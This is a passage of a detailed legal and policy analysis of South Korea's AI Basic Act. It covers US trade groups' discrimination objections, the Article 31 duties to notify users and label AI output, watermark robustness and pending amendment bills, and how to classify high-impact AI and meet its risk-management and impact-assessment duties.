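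Accounts differ on whether the ministry can impose a fine in such a case before the grace period ends. The International Trade Administration applies the exception to both investigations and fines. Choi and colleagues say that the ministry will issue no fines at all in the first year, and Yoo, writing in December 2025, mentions a temporary suspension of fines even for serious violations. A provider involved in a fatal accident would be unwise to assume that it won't be fined. Its liability under other Korean laws would probably matter far more than a fine of 30 million won.

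The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027 if the ministry keeps its promise of at least one year. Min's article calls it a "multi-year" period, but in September 2025 the ministry had committed only to the one-year minimum. It also said then that it might treat companies differently depending on their industry and size.

The ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still confused about how to label output and how to tell whether a system is high-impact. This partly supports BSA's warning about the short preparation time. It also suggests that delay alone would not have solved the problem, because companies already had the guidelines and still could not work out the answers.

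### The American objections

American companies also presented their objections as a trade issue. CCIA's comments of October 2025 address most of the duties in the draft decree, but its charge of discrimination concerns the safety duties, which apply to AI trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. CCIA argues that this threshold would mostly cover American developers and leave out their Korean and Chinese competitors. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considers comparable in ability to the models the rule would cover, but that took much less computing power to train. CCIA warns that this could conflict with Korea's non-discrimination commitments under the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the US–Korea free trade agreement (KORUS).

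The rule's wording gives this claim little support, since a Korean company that trains a large enough model has the same duties as a foreign one. The ministry also took the threshold partly from American sources. It cited a US national security memorandum, and California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. In September 2025 the ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, had yet reached 10^26 operations, though it expected some to do so soon.

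But under the WTO's rules on services, identical treatment can still count as discrimination if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers. If all the models above the threshold were American and equally capable Korean ones stayed below it, the United States could argue that the rule discriminates. It would still have to show that the rule imposes a real disadvantage, and CCIA itself calls the safety duties "not onerous" and in line with what companies already do voluntarily. CCIA's criticism of the threshold as policy is stronger, since computing power is a poor measure of danger if models trained with less of it can do the same things. CCIA prefers a test based on capabilities, which would probably bring more Korean and Chinese models under the rules without exempting the American ones.

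CCIA also wanted only deployers to have the duties to inform users and label output, because a developer abroad often cannot see how its customers present its model. It also asked Korea to accept compliance with comparable foreign disclosure rules. The draft decree gave operators of high-impact AI credit for similar measures under other laws, but it did not recognise foreign disclosure rules in this way. A company that labels images for the European market therefore has the extra work of checking the Korean rules separately, though Naver would face the same two sets of rules if it sold its image generator in Europe.

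Another of CCIA's complaints applies equally to Korean companies. The draft decree required operators of high-impact AI to publish the main points of their risk management on their websites, except for trade secrets. CCIA objected that the Act does not require publication and that the exception does not cover other sensitive material, such as security details.

The domestic representative requirement treats foreign companies differently more clearly, because only they can have to appoint one. BSA did not ask the ministry to drop the requirement, but it wanted the revenue test to count only sales to users in Korea. Otherwise a large company with hardly any Korean business could have to appoint a representative. The final decree still counts total revenue. Even so, the requirement mostly gives the ministry someone in the country to contact, which it already has with a Korean company. The cost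 of a representative is also small for a company with annual sales of 1 trillion won. The discrimination argument therefore seems weak here too, although BSA's test would fit the rule's purpose better.

The wider digital trade dispute between the United States and South Korea mainly concerned laws other than the AI Basic Act. The US Trade Representative's 2025 report on foreign trade barriers criticised Korean policies on network fees, online platforms, map data and cloud security. In their joint fact sheet of November 2025, the two countries committed to ensuring that American companies face no discrimination or unnecessary barriers in laws on digital services. The fact sheet names network usage fees and platform regulation, but not the AI Basic Act. The commitment is broad enough for Washington to raise the Act later, especially if the ministry begins to fine American developers.

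There is little sign that trade pressure changed the decree. About six weeks after the fact sheet, the ministry announced only minor amendments to the draft, and the decree that took effect in January kept the computing threshold and the representative requirement. The ministry did make concessions on fines and investigations, but Korean start-ups had also demanded them.

The US government's advice to exporters is much calmer than the trade groups' comments. In 2025 the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* described the law as creating both opportunities and new compliance requirements. The agency's 2026 guidance calls the Korean system more flexible than the EU's and says Korea remains attractive. Because the agency's job is to help American companies export, it has reason to be encouraging, and its guidance wouldn't normally contain formal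 trade complaints. Still, it treats the Act as something American companies can manage with normal preparation.

### The Korean complaint

Korean internet companies have long made the opposite complaint, that Korean regulators enforce the rules against domestic companies while foreign rivals escape them. They call this "reverse discrimination" (*yeokchabyeol*). Under the AI Basic Act, the complaint would be that Naver has to label its images and answer the ministry's questions, while a foreign competitor can ignore both requirements.

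The Act's duties on labelling, safety and high-impact AI are the same for Korean and foreign companies. On paper, foreign providers have slightly more to do because of the requirement to appoint a domestic representative.

Enforcement is less equal, because officials can visit an office in Seoul but need the company's cooperation to visit one in San Francisco. BSA inadvertently supports the Korean complaint on this point by warning that investigations will be especially burdensome for companies with data centres, laboratories and offices in Korea, and that this could discourage investment there. By the same logic, inspections are little threat to a company with nothing in Korea. Physical presence therefore matters more than nationality, and an American developer with a Seoul office is in much the same position as Naver.

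The flat limit on fines also helps large companies, most obviously the foreign giants. A fine of 30 million won would be 3 percent of annual revenue for a Korean start-up that takes in 1 billion won, but only 0.003 percent for a company that takes in 1 trillion won. If Korea tied its maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, the Korean companies would have less to complain about, but American trade groups would probably object more strongly.

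The Korean complaint is most convincing for small and medium-sized foreign providers. The largest ones have offices in Korea or must appoint a representative, and they have a reputation to protect with Korean customers. Min argues that the thresholds exempt all but the biggest global companies from appointing a representative. A foreign start-up below the thresholds can sell an image generator to Koreans, ignore a corrective order and leave the fine unpaid, which a Korean start-up with the same product and number of users cannot do. The ministry would have few ways to make the foreign company comply.

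## January 2026: telling users about AI and labelling its output

The foreign AI services that Koreans use most all generate text or images, so Article 31, on transparency, is probably the first part of the Act their providers have to deal with. The International Trade Administration calls transparency the most immediate compliance issue for foreign AI companies. Article 31's three duties took effect on 22 January 2026. Operators must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, label the output of generative AI, and give clear notice when AI produces sound, images or video that people could mistake for real.

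Article 23 of the decree (Article 22 in the draft that CCIA commented on) sets out the accepted methods, and the ministry's transparency guideline applies them to particular services and file types. The ministry released a revised guideline on 27 January, five days after the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The guideline may change again. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* quotes the ministry's promise to keep refining it during the grace period.

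| | Advance notice, 31(1) | Label on output, 31(2) | Notice on realistic media, 31(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Generative or high-impact AI | Generative AI | Any AI system whose sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality |
| When | Before use | When the operator provides the output | When the operator provides the output |
| Form | Terms, contract, manual, screen or sign | A mark people can perceive, or a machine-readable mark plus at least one text or spoken notice | A notice or mark that users can clearly recognise |
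| Fine | Directly | After the company ignores an order | After the company ignores an order |

All three duties fall on the business that directly provides the service to users, according to the ministry's explanation in Digital Today. Eichen writes that they fall only on deployers. The two descriptions are equivalent if a developer that runs its own consumer service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, also counts as a deployer.

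### Advance notice

According to Shin & Kim, an operator can give the advance notice in the terms of use, during sign-up, in a contract, on a screen in the app or, for a service at a physical location, on a sign that customers will see before they start. A sentence in the terms of use is therefore enough, even though few people read them.

Eichen thinks the duty to tell users about high-impact AI also covers services in which the customer never interacts with the AI. On this reading, a lender that scores applications with AI would have to tell borrowers that it does so, even if they only fill in an ordinary web form.

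*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the ministry fines companies only if they ignore a corrective order, except that it can fine them for failing to give advance notice without first issuing an order.

### Labels on generated output

Article 31(2) covers all generative AI output, including text and computer code. The decree allows two kinds of mark. Perceptible marks include a logo on a picture or a spoken statement in a recording. Machine-readable marks include metadata (information stored in the file alongside the content) and digital watermarks (patterns hidden in the content itself). Machine-readable marks must still be accompanied by at least one text or spoken notice to the user.

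For files that users save, the guideline places this notice at the moment of download, so it informs only the person who downloads the file. If that person forwards a cartoon with an invisible watermark, the recipient sees no label or notice, and only software that looks for the watermark will find it. Jie's summary, that metadata is allowed for content nobody would mistake for real, omits the extra notice.

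The form of the label also depends on whether the output leaves the service. If it stays inside, the operator can put the label in the interface. According to Shin & Kim, a chatbot can begin with a notice or keep a logo in the chat window, and if the window is small, the text can appear when the user points at an icon. A voice assistant has to identify itself before use, but not at every request. Games can mark an AI character in its name or its first line of dialogue. Office software needs a logo and a prior notice, but does not have to label each paragraph it drafts.

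If users can download or share the output, the file itself must be labelled, even if the interface already displays a notice about the AI. The table follows Shin & Kim's summary of the guideline.

| Exported output | Mark people can perceive | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Statement in the document header | File metadata |
| Computer code | Note in the project description or the code comments | – |
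| Image | Logo in the image | Watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Watermark or metadata |
| Sound | Spoken notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
| Slides | Note on part of the first slide | Metadata, such as the author field |

### Realistic sound, images and video

Article 31(3) covers any AI-generated sound, image or video that is hard to distinguish from reality. Korean lawyers and officials call this material deepfakes, but the provision is broader than the everyday meaning of that word. As worded, it does not require the output to show a real person or be intended to deceive, so a photorealistic picture of an invented kitchen would count. It does not cover text, so an invented news report needs only the ordinary label.

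Users must be able to recognise the notice clearly, so an invisible mark is not enough for these outputs. The operator must also consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of its main users. A realistic video needs a mark throughout, such as a logo that stays on screen. For sound, a short statement at the start is enough under the guideline. Anyone can cut off those first few seconds, which makes a cloned voice easier to misuse than a fake video.

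The decree also allows operators to deliver the notice through software, as long as users can readily perceive it. That might cover a badge that a video player displays when it reads a file's metadata. But the guideline accepts only marks that people can perceive, so providers take a risk if they rely on other companies' players to show the badge.

The operator must still give the notice for artistic and creative works, but it can do so in a way that does not interfere with their exhibition or enjoyment. For example, it can give the notice at a different time from the main content or by non-visible means.

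### Exemptions

Article 23(4) of the decree lifts all or part of the duties if the use of AI is obvious or the operator uses the AI only for its internal business. The ministry can add exemptions by notice. Shin & Kim explain that the use of AI can be obvious from the product's name, text on the screen or on the product's exterior, or the output itself.

Companies seem reluctant to rely on the exemptions. 정 (2026), in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper for the Korean start-up network Startup Alliance, reports that companies struggle to find examples of how the exemptions work in practice. They are therefore cautious and may label more than the law requires. A chat service with "AI" in its name can probably skip the advance notice safely. Relying on the exemption is much riskier for a picture that leaves the service, because people who see it elsewhere may not know where it came from.

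Jie describes personal and non-commercial use as excluded too, but the distinction between users and operators does not depend on money. A YouTuber with advertising income is still a user, and a company that offers the public a free image generator is an operator.

### A foreign chatbot used directly

If a student in Busan uses a chatbot that an American developer runs from the United States, the developer owes the student all three duties because it provides the service itself.

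The provider can tell the student in the chat window, before the first message, that generative AI writes the answers. This message probably serves as both the advance notice and the label on the conversation, because the guideline accepts an initial notice for chat services. It should be in Korean, since an English notice would be hard to defend if many users could not read it.

The developer has more to do when the student exports something from the service. An essay saved as a document needs a statement in its header or metadata, and if the developer chooses metadata, it also has to show a message when the student downloads the file. A program needs a comment in the code. A cartoon can carry either a logo or an invisible mark with a message, but a lifelike picture of two politicians shaking hands needs a visible mark. If the student copies a paragraph from the chat window into an email,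 the label isn't copied with it, and the guideline's method for text, as Shin & Kim describe it, is for text in files.

### A foreign image model inside a Korean app

A Korean photo app might send its users' pictures to a foreign developer's model and return them as portraits in different styles. The app company must give users the notice and the labels because it provides the service they use.

The foreign model still affects how easily the app can comply. If the model's developer already embeds a watermark in every image, the app can presumably use it as the machine-readable label on cartoon-style portraits. The app would have to make sure its own resizing and compression leave the watermark intact, and show the message when users save a picture. If the model adds no watermark, the app must add its own mark, and a visible logo is the simplest. In either case, realistic portraits need a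 mark that people can perceive.

The foreign developer may also have a duty here, but this is less certain. Shin & Kim write that Article 31 applies to operators that ultimately deliver a product to end users, but their chart of a similar supply chain in the film industry lists the developer among the companies that must comply. A cautious developer can easily meet part of this possible duty by stating in its contract with the app company that the model is generative AI, since a contract is an accepted place for the advance notice.

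If the app company's marketing staff use the same model to make a poster, the company is then a user, and the Act does not require a label on the poster. Shin & Kim mention a bill that would amend the Network Act, Korea's main law on online services, to impose labelling duties on those who publish advertisements.

### A film made with AI

Suppose a Korean studio uses a foreign video generator to create a crowd scene. The generator's provider is the operator and the studio is its user. Because the crowd looks real, the provider would normally have to display a logo throughout the clip, which would make the clip useless for a film. The exception for artistic works solves this problem in principle, but when its system generates a clip, the provider may not know whether it will be used in a film or in a fraudulent advertisement.

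The studio may edit out any label on the clip. Shin & Kim find no legal basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing marks during distribution. Even a film made entirely of generated scenes could reach cinemas without any mention of AI, and neither the studio nor the cinema would have broken the Act.

Games are harder, because a game can contain a live AI service. At a seminar in August 2026, Jeong Ho-seon of the law firm Hwawoo said that a game company whose artists and writers use AI tools internally is only a user, but it becomes a deployer once it builds AI characters or live text generation into the game (문 (2026), in *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"*). When asked whether a screenshot with AI elements then needs a label, Jeong thought that labelling every screenshot would be excessive and nearly impossible, and that a general notice on the loading screen or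 in the terms, together with internal records of AI use, would be an adequate defence.

Jeong's advice is sensible in practice, but it fits poorly with the guideline's rule that exported output must carry its own label. A foreign game publisher that wants to follow the advice could ask the ministry's support desk about it first.

### What foreign providers have changed

Foreign providers have made their clearest recent changes for Europe. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark called Textgrain in response to the EU AI Act's transparency rules. It slightly adjusts the model's word choices to create a statistical pattern that software can detect. OpenAI planned to introduce it in the EU within weeks for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Anthropic has used a similar watermark in the EU since August, and Google's Gemini has one called SynthID-Text. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 앤트로픽 이어 AI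 생성 텍스트에 워터마크…EU 먼저*, reports no matching change for Korea and leaves open whether OpenAI will extend its watermark there.

OpenAI may be complying with Korean law despite leaving Korea out. Article 31 requires a label, which can be a notice in the chat window or a line in a document header, but it does not require a watermark. Even if OpenAI used a watermark, it would still need a notice, because the decree requires one with every machine-readable mark. Providers can add notices and logos without announcing them, so the lack of news about Korea is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

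A global service also has to decide which users should see the Korean labels. 정 asks whether a provider can realistically identify users in Korea by their internet addresses, and warns that uncertainty could lead companies to delay features in Korea or offer a narrower service there. Showing the same labels everywhere would be simpler. A line in a chat window is easy to add, but a provider may hesitate to put a visible logo on every realistic image worldwide because of one country's rule.

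### Questions to the support desk

Transparency accounted for 212 (46 percent) of the support desk's 461 online consultations up to late September 2026. Another 117 (25 percent) concerned how to tell whether a system is high-impact, according to 조. Transparency's share is large partly because the duty covers many companies. Any business that puts a generative chatbot on its website has to consider Article 31, while high-impact AI is limited to the listed fields.

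조 also reports that companies say they can hardly use invisible watermarks, because they still have to notify the user in text or speech, which reduces the benefit of hiding the mark. The complaint about convenience is fair, but without the notice, an ordinary user would have no way of knowing that the label was there.

### Labels that disappear

정 gives the fullest account of how labels get lost. Text loses its label when someone copies and pastes it. Images and videos can lose theirs when people screenshot, crop, edit or re-upload them. 정 therefore asks whether the law should judge an operator only by what it does when it first provides the content, since the operator cannot control what happens afterwards.

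Hidden watermarks in text are fragile too. OpenAI reports that its detector recognises 92 percent of unedited passages of 400 tokens (words or parts of words). Replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms lowers the rate to 66 percent, and replacing a quarter lowers it to 17 percent. OpenAI is also giving the detector first to approved institutions and researchers, so most readers could not check a text even if its watermark were intact.

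The ministry has described watermarks as "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes. The labels do some good by that modest standard, because many people share content without altering it and a logo across a whole video takes some effort to remove. The labels are least effective against people who want to deceive, since those people have the strongest reason to remove them.

Social media and streaming companies could help by preserving the labels, but the Act does not clearly require them to. Park Ji-yeon, head of the technology and media group at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, made this criticism at a seminar on 16 November 2026. Park wants a separate law requiring platforms to keep the labels, and thinks it would work better than amending the AI Basic Act again (ZDNet Korea). Such a law would probably affect foreign companies more than Article 31 does in this area, since YouTube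 and Instagram carry a great deal of AI content from other companies' systems.

정 also warns against too many labels. If people see a label on every corrected photograph, they may stop noticing the label on a fake video of a candidate. 정 would keep strong, visible labels for deepfakes that harm real people, false information about elections or finance, and fraud, and relax the rules for harmless uses such as camera filters.

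### Who should do the marking

Critics also disagree about which company should carry the duty. An unnamed legal expert quoted by 조 argues that model developers should mark the output, because they have the technical means to embed an invisible watermark. A small Korean firm that sends requests to a foreign model often cannot embed one and has to add a logo afterwards. CCIA argued in 2025 that only deployers should carry the duty.

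Each argument is convincing for a different kind of label, because the developer controls how the model generates a picture and the deployer controls the screen on which the user sees it. As a compromise, 정 suggests leaving the main responsibility with the company that deals with the user while taking the developer's role into account. 김 (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"*, reports a call for Korea to go further by defining separate responsibilities for development, operation and distribution, and clearer exemptions.

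### Ahn Cheol-soo's bill

Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 that would divide the labelling duty. Developers would mark output in a machine-readable form, and the companies that build services on their models would add a label that users can recognise (안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bill was still before the responsible committee in late September.

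This would be a considerable change for foreign developers. The developer behind the Korean photo app would itself have to mark every image, although it never deals with the app's users. OpenAI leaves its text watermark off by default for customers who use its programming interface, and lets each of them turn it on. Under Ahn's bill, OpenAI might have to turn it on for Korean customers or find another machine-readable mark.

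The bill would also give operators less choice. Today a company can put a logo on a cartoon and skip the watermark. If developers and deployers each had to add their own kind of mark, the same picture would need both. 정 had warned in April that requiring both would burden the industry, particularly start-ups, for which a simple visible mark may be the easiest way to comply. Large foreign developers that already watermark their output for Europe would find the change easier than small Korean developers with no such system.

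### Kim Woo-young's bill

Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and sixteen other members introduced a bill on 8 July 2026 to address a different complaint, that Article 31 covers trivial uses of AI. The bill would remove the labelling duty when AI only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's data or its meaning. According to ZDNet Korea, the current rules may cover simple edits such as background generation, colour correction and tidying up an image. Kim argues that the law should stop people from hiding their use of AI without discouraging those who use it as an ordinary creative tool.

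The wording closely resembles an exception in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, so a foreign provider could probably apply much the same test in both markets. The wording would also help with a problem 정 raises, the status of tools that convert content from one form to another. Translation, subtitles for a recording and software that reads a book aloud to a blind person all aim to preserve the meaning of the original. Summaries are a less clear case, because omissions can change the meaning.

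Background generation is the most doubtful example. Putting a new background behind a handbag in an online shop misleads hardly anyone, but adding a cheering crowd behind a politician at an empty rally changes the picture's meaning. The bill joins its two conditions with "or", so an edit that counts as standard might not need a label even if it changes the meaning. The Assembly could avoid this by keeping the clear notice under Article 31(3) for all realistic images, however simple the edit.

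Kim's bill would also require only the least intrusive notice necessary, and would replace "artistic or creative works" with "cultural products", a term from Korea's law on promoting cultural industries. The new term should make it easier to tell whether a commercial film or game qualifies, but the provider of a video generator would still have to guess what its customer will make with the clip.

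## Early 2026: which uses count as high-impact AI

The rules on high-impact AI cover far fewer products than the labelling rules, but they impose much heavier duties. These include a risk management system, explanations of results, a named supervisor and five years of records.

On 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, the ministry published a guideline on how to judge whether a product counts as high-impact AI. It adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). Companies were still unsure in September, when high-impact status was the second most common subject at the ministry's support desk.

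### The listed fields

AI is high-impact if it is used in a field listed in Article 2(4) and could seriously affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. The article names ten fields and lets the decree add more, but the ministry added none when it drafted the decree. The table follows CSET's translation, and its last column gives example products.

| | Field | What it covers | Possible product |
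|---|---|---|---|
| a | Energy | Supply of energy | Software that balances a power grid |
| b | Drinking water | Production processes | Controls for a treatment plant |
| c | Health care | Systems for providing and using health care | Allocation of hospital beds |
| d | Medical devices | Development and use, including digital devices | Analysis of chest X-rays |
| e | Nuclear power | Safe management of nuclear materials and facilities | Reactor monitoring |
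| f | Police biometrics | Analysis of faces, fingerprints and similar data for criminal investigations or arrests | Matching a suspect to camera footage |
| g | Decisions about individuals | Judgments or evaluations that seriously affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening | Ranking of job applicants |
| h | Transport | Main operation of vehicles, facilities and systems | Driverless taxis |
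| i | Public decisions | Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services | Checks on benefit claims |
| j | Schools | Assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school | Essay marking |

Eight of the ten fields are defined by reference to another statute, such as the Energy Act or the Medical Devices Act. A company that sells medical devices in Korea will usually know that the Act covers its products. Field (g) has no such definition, and the words "such as" in its text allow it to cover uses other than hiring and lending. Most disputes about high-impact AI concern this field.

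The list also leaves out some uses that can do harm. An AI system that marks university essays is outside field (j), although field (g) might cover it if the marks decide who gets a degree. Face recognition at an office door is outside field (f) because it is unrelated to criminal investigations. Yet the ministry's impact assessment guideline gives a similar entry system as an example of a threat to equality, because it recognises people of a certain race less reliably and makes them go through extra checks. Such a system is not high-impact unless it falls in another listed field, even if it treats people badly.

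### How serious the effect must be

The second condition is harder to apply because neither the Act nor the decree gives a threshold, such as an error rate or a number of people affected. Article 25 of the decree tells the ministry what to consider. The impact assessment guideline quotes the draft version, which lists the following:

- whether the use falls in a listed field
- the effect, severity and frequency of the risks to life, safety and basic rights, and any special features of the field
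- the result of the operator's own review
- the advice of an expert committee, if the ministry consulted one
- anything else the ministry specifies by notice

The decree has no formula for combining severity and frequency. A diagnostic tool that very rarely misses a fatal condition could qualify as high-impact because the harm is severe, and a hiring tool that slightly disadvantages thousands of women could qualify because the harm is frequent.

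Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) summarises the ministry's September 2025 draft guideline on high-impact status. Under the draft, companies should consider how essential the rights at stake are and how much the AI increases the risk to them. They can use numerical indicators, but should also weigh the system's purpose, functions and context, including its positive effects and social acceptability.

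Counting positive effects is questionable. A system that allocates intensive care beds may save many lives, but that does not make its mistakes less serious for patients who are denied a bed. If a large benefit could take a product out of the high-impact category, the duties in Article 34 might not apply to some of the most consequential systems. The criterion makes more sense for borderline products, where the possible harm is modest.

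### When a human makes the final decision

Having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends is probably not enough on its own to avoid high-impact status, though many companies would like to rely on it. Human approval is not among the factors in Article 25.

Field (g) covers "evaluations" as well as judgments, so a score can qualify even if a manager makes the decision. Article 34 also requires human oversight of high-impact AI. If any human involvement took a system out of the category, a company could escape all the duties by fulfilling this one. One of the main examples in the ministry's guideline on operators' duties is a chest X-ray tool that only assists doctors, who make the final diagnosis.

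Human review can still affect the second condition, because a careful reviewer catches mistakes. At a seminar on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said that a company whose staff consult an AI score must establish how much the score influenced the result, and called for clearer criteria (ZDNet Korea). One practical test is how often the staff disagree with the AI. If a recruiter reads every application and regularly overrules the ranking, the employer can reasonably argue that the tool has little effect. The argument is weak if the recruiter sees only the top twenty names, since nobody has reviewed the applicants the AI ranked lower.

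### Asking the ministry for confirmation

According to the duties guideline, an operator can start fulfilling the duties without asking the ministry if its own check under Article 33 shows that its product is high-impact. The confirmation procedure is for operators that are unsure whether their product qualifies.

The steps below follow the draft decree quoted in the impact assessment guideline.

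1. The operator submits a form with an overview of the product, an overview of the training data, and material showing how the system works and what results it produces.
2. The ministry replies within 30 days. It can extend this once by up to 30 days if the product is complex or important, but must explain the delay in writing. It may consult an expert committee and other authorities.
3. An operator that disagrees has 10 days from receiving the answer to request a review.
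4. The ministry must then consult the expert committee and reply within another 30 days.

The whole process can therefore take about 100 days. Article 33 does not require the operator to wait for the result before launching, but an operator that launches first may have to add the Article 34 measures to a product that customers already use.

The ministry does not appear to have published any confirmations, and companies may have little reason to request one. An operator that does so has to disclose information about its training data, and the ministry's answer may leave it with duties it could otherwise have argued did not apply. A request makes most sense for a foreign vendor whose Korean customers want proof that a product is not high-impact. Because the ministry takes the operator's own review into account, the vendor should document its reasoning before it applies.

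### The duties under Article 34

Article 34 lists five specific duties, and a sixth item covers any further measures that the National AI Strategy Committee adopts. The five apply to developers and deployers, though the decree lets a deployer rely on some of a developer's work. The duties guideline explains what each involves and matches it to Korean technical guidance, the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A foreign company that already follows the EU act or the US framework can use this comparison to see which existing documents it can reuse.

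The first duty is risk management. The operator needs a written plan for identifying risks, judging their severity and frequency, dealing with them and checking whether the measures worked. The operator can eliminate a risk (by removing a feature, for example), reduce it, monitor it or, if it is minor, accept it. Developers focus on risks from design and training, and deployers on risks in actual use. Deployers should update their risk assessment using complaints and accident reports.

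The operator must also put someone in charge of risk management. A small firm can give the job to an existing employee, but the guideline recommends keeping the role separate from product development. It gives the examples of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models before release, and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which reviews products before launch. The largest foreign developers may therefore need few organisational changes.

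The second duty is to be able to explain the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and the training data, as far as technically possible. The developer documents how the system works, its limits, and the format, size, sources and preparation of the data, but can decide how much of the data overview to pass on. The deployer writes a procedure for answering users' requests, including who answers and by when; the guideline suggests 60 days as a possible deadline. A result that substantially affects someone's rights needs an individual explanation, while a general description of the system is enough for less important results.

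Third, the operator must have a plan to protect users. The guideline links this duty to testing, defences against attacks on the data or model, a safe mode for malfunctions, and ways to collect users' feedback. Deployers should also let users object to a decision, for example by having a human expert review it. This partly makes up for the Act's lack of an appeal procedure, but only for users, so it usually does not help a rejected job applicant.

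The fourth duty is human oversight. Depending on the risk, a person can be involved all the time or step in only in exceptional cases. The operator can appoint existing staff, but it must define when they should intervene and give them the authority to do so at once. An operator would not meet this standard if a supervisor who noticed a medical tool malfunctioning needed three managers' permission to switch it off.

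Finally, the operator has to document all these measures and keep the evidence for five years. The guideline provides a template called a "safety and trust document", but operators can adapt it or refer to their existing internal records.

Article 27 of the decree also requires operators to post some of this information at their premises or on their website. According to Shin & Kim, this includes the main points of the risk management and explanation plans, the user protection measures, and the name and contact details of the people who supervise the AI. Operators can leave out trade secrets. The duties guideline advises them to describe their management and users' rights instead of technical specifications. Naming individual supervisors may be awkward for a foreign company, since a general support address would not be enough.

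### The draft notice of March 2026

Most of the detail above comes from the non-binding guideline. Article 34(2) allows the ministry to set out the measures in a notice as well. The ministry issued a draft in March 2026 but had not adopted it by late October.

The duties guideline quotes two articles of the notice without dating the version. Article 4 requires developers and deployers to have a risk management policy and an organisation to carry it out. They must follow the risk management plan from the AI's development to its retirement, update it regularly and record the changes. Article 5 requires them to make the AI transparent and explainable, maintain an overview of the training data, and decide for themselves what users need to know. Deployers must also publish the main points of the explanation procedure, such as the responsible department, or give them to users in writing.

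The notice is worded as if it were mandatory, but Article 34(2) only lets the ministry "recommend" that operators follow it, so adopting it might change less than the wording suggests. A company that manages its risks effectively in another way would probably not violate Article 34. The ministry could still use the notice as a standard for judging whether a company's measures are adequate.

Until then, companies have to work with the Act's short list and the decree's rules on publication and records. A foreign vendor preparing for the end of the grace period could reasonably use the guideline as its plan. The guideline is much more detailed than the quoted articles, so a company that follows it should already meet most of their requirements.

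### Impact assessments under Article 35

Under Article 35, operators need only make an effort to assess how a high-impact product affects basic rights before they provide it. The strongest incentive to do the assessment is commercial, because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

The draft of Article 28 of the decree lists seven things an assessment must contain:

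- the people or groups the product may affect
- the basic rights at stake
- the nature and extent of the social and economic effects on those rights
- how people use the AI
- the indicators and method behind the assessment
- measures to prevent, reduce or repair harm
- a plan for any improvements the assessment shows to be necessary

The operator can do the impact assessment itself or hire someone else. The impact assessment guideline recommends starting with how the product works, then imagining what could go wrong, and then deciding which risks are realistic. Its main example is a hospital system that prioritises emergency patients using a model trained on biased data, with homelessness as one of the variables used to rate urgency. The system directs a homeless patient to an alcohol programme, and the delay in treatment endangers the patient's life. The assessment should also consider people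 the system affects indirectly, such as the patient's family and the doctors whose judgement it distorts.

The method requires a company to examine more than average accuracy. A triage system could perform well overall and still fail homeless patients, who make up a small part of the test data. But the company chooses the scenarios and estimates their likelihood itself, so the result depends heavily on whether the company wants to find problems.

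Foreign companies can use evidence from other assessments, including the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment and evaluations under the international standards ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005. The ministry has not yet settled the conditions for formally recognising these assessments. Under the guideline, companies decide for themselves whether products on the market before 22 January 2026 need an assessment.

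### Hiring

Suppose an American company sells Korean employers a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Article 2(4) lists hiring, so the tool meets the first condition. It very probably meets the second too, because it affects every applicant. The impact assessment guideline's examples of threats to the freedom to choose an occupation include a biased hiring system that shuts out people from certain backgrounds.

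The vendor's risk plan should cover indirect discrimination, where the model uses something like a postcode or an employment gap as a proxy for a characteristic it should ignore. The vendor must be able to explain the main reasons for a ranking, give employers a way to question it, and appoint someone who can suspend the tool if it malfunctions. It must also keep the evidence for five years, which is longer than many employers keep applications.

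The employer is probably a user. In the guideline's similar example of a company that sells pupil assessment software, the company is the operator, the school is the user and the pupil is the affected person. By analogy, the vendor owes its explanation to the employer, not the applicant. The applicant has only the limited rights under Article 3 and privacy law.

Other recruitment software may fall outside the category. A calendar that arranges interviews does not evaluate anyone, and a chatbot that drafts job advertisements is generative AI but not high-impact. The classification of a program that only copies CVs into a database is less certain. If it regularly misreads foreign degrees and the employer filters by degree, its errors affect who gets an interview.

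### Medical uses

An AI tool that looks for disease in chest X-rays is also fairly clearly high-impact, because it is a medical device and a missed cancer can kill the patient. A foreign manufacturer with an approved device may have little left to do under Article 34, since similar measures taken under Korea's law on digital medical products count towards it.

The duties guideline uses such a tool as an example of how an explanation could work. A user asks why the AI rated a disease as likely when other tests disagree. Customer service passes the request to the product team, which retrieves the image and the system's logs. The developers use a heat map to see which parts of the image influenced the result. The sample reply says that the tool found an unusual shadow like those seen in confirmed lung cancer patients, warns that it is less accurate for rare diseases, and leaves the final judgement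 to the doctors.

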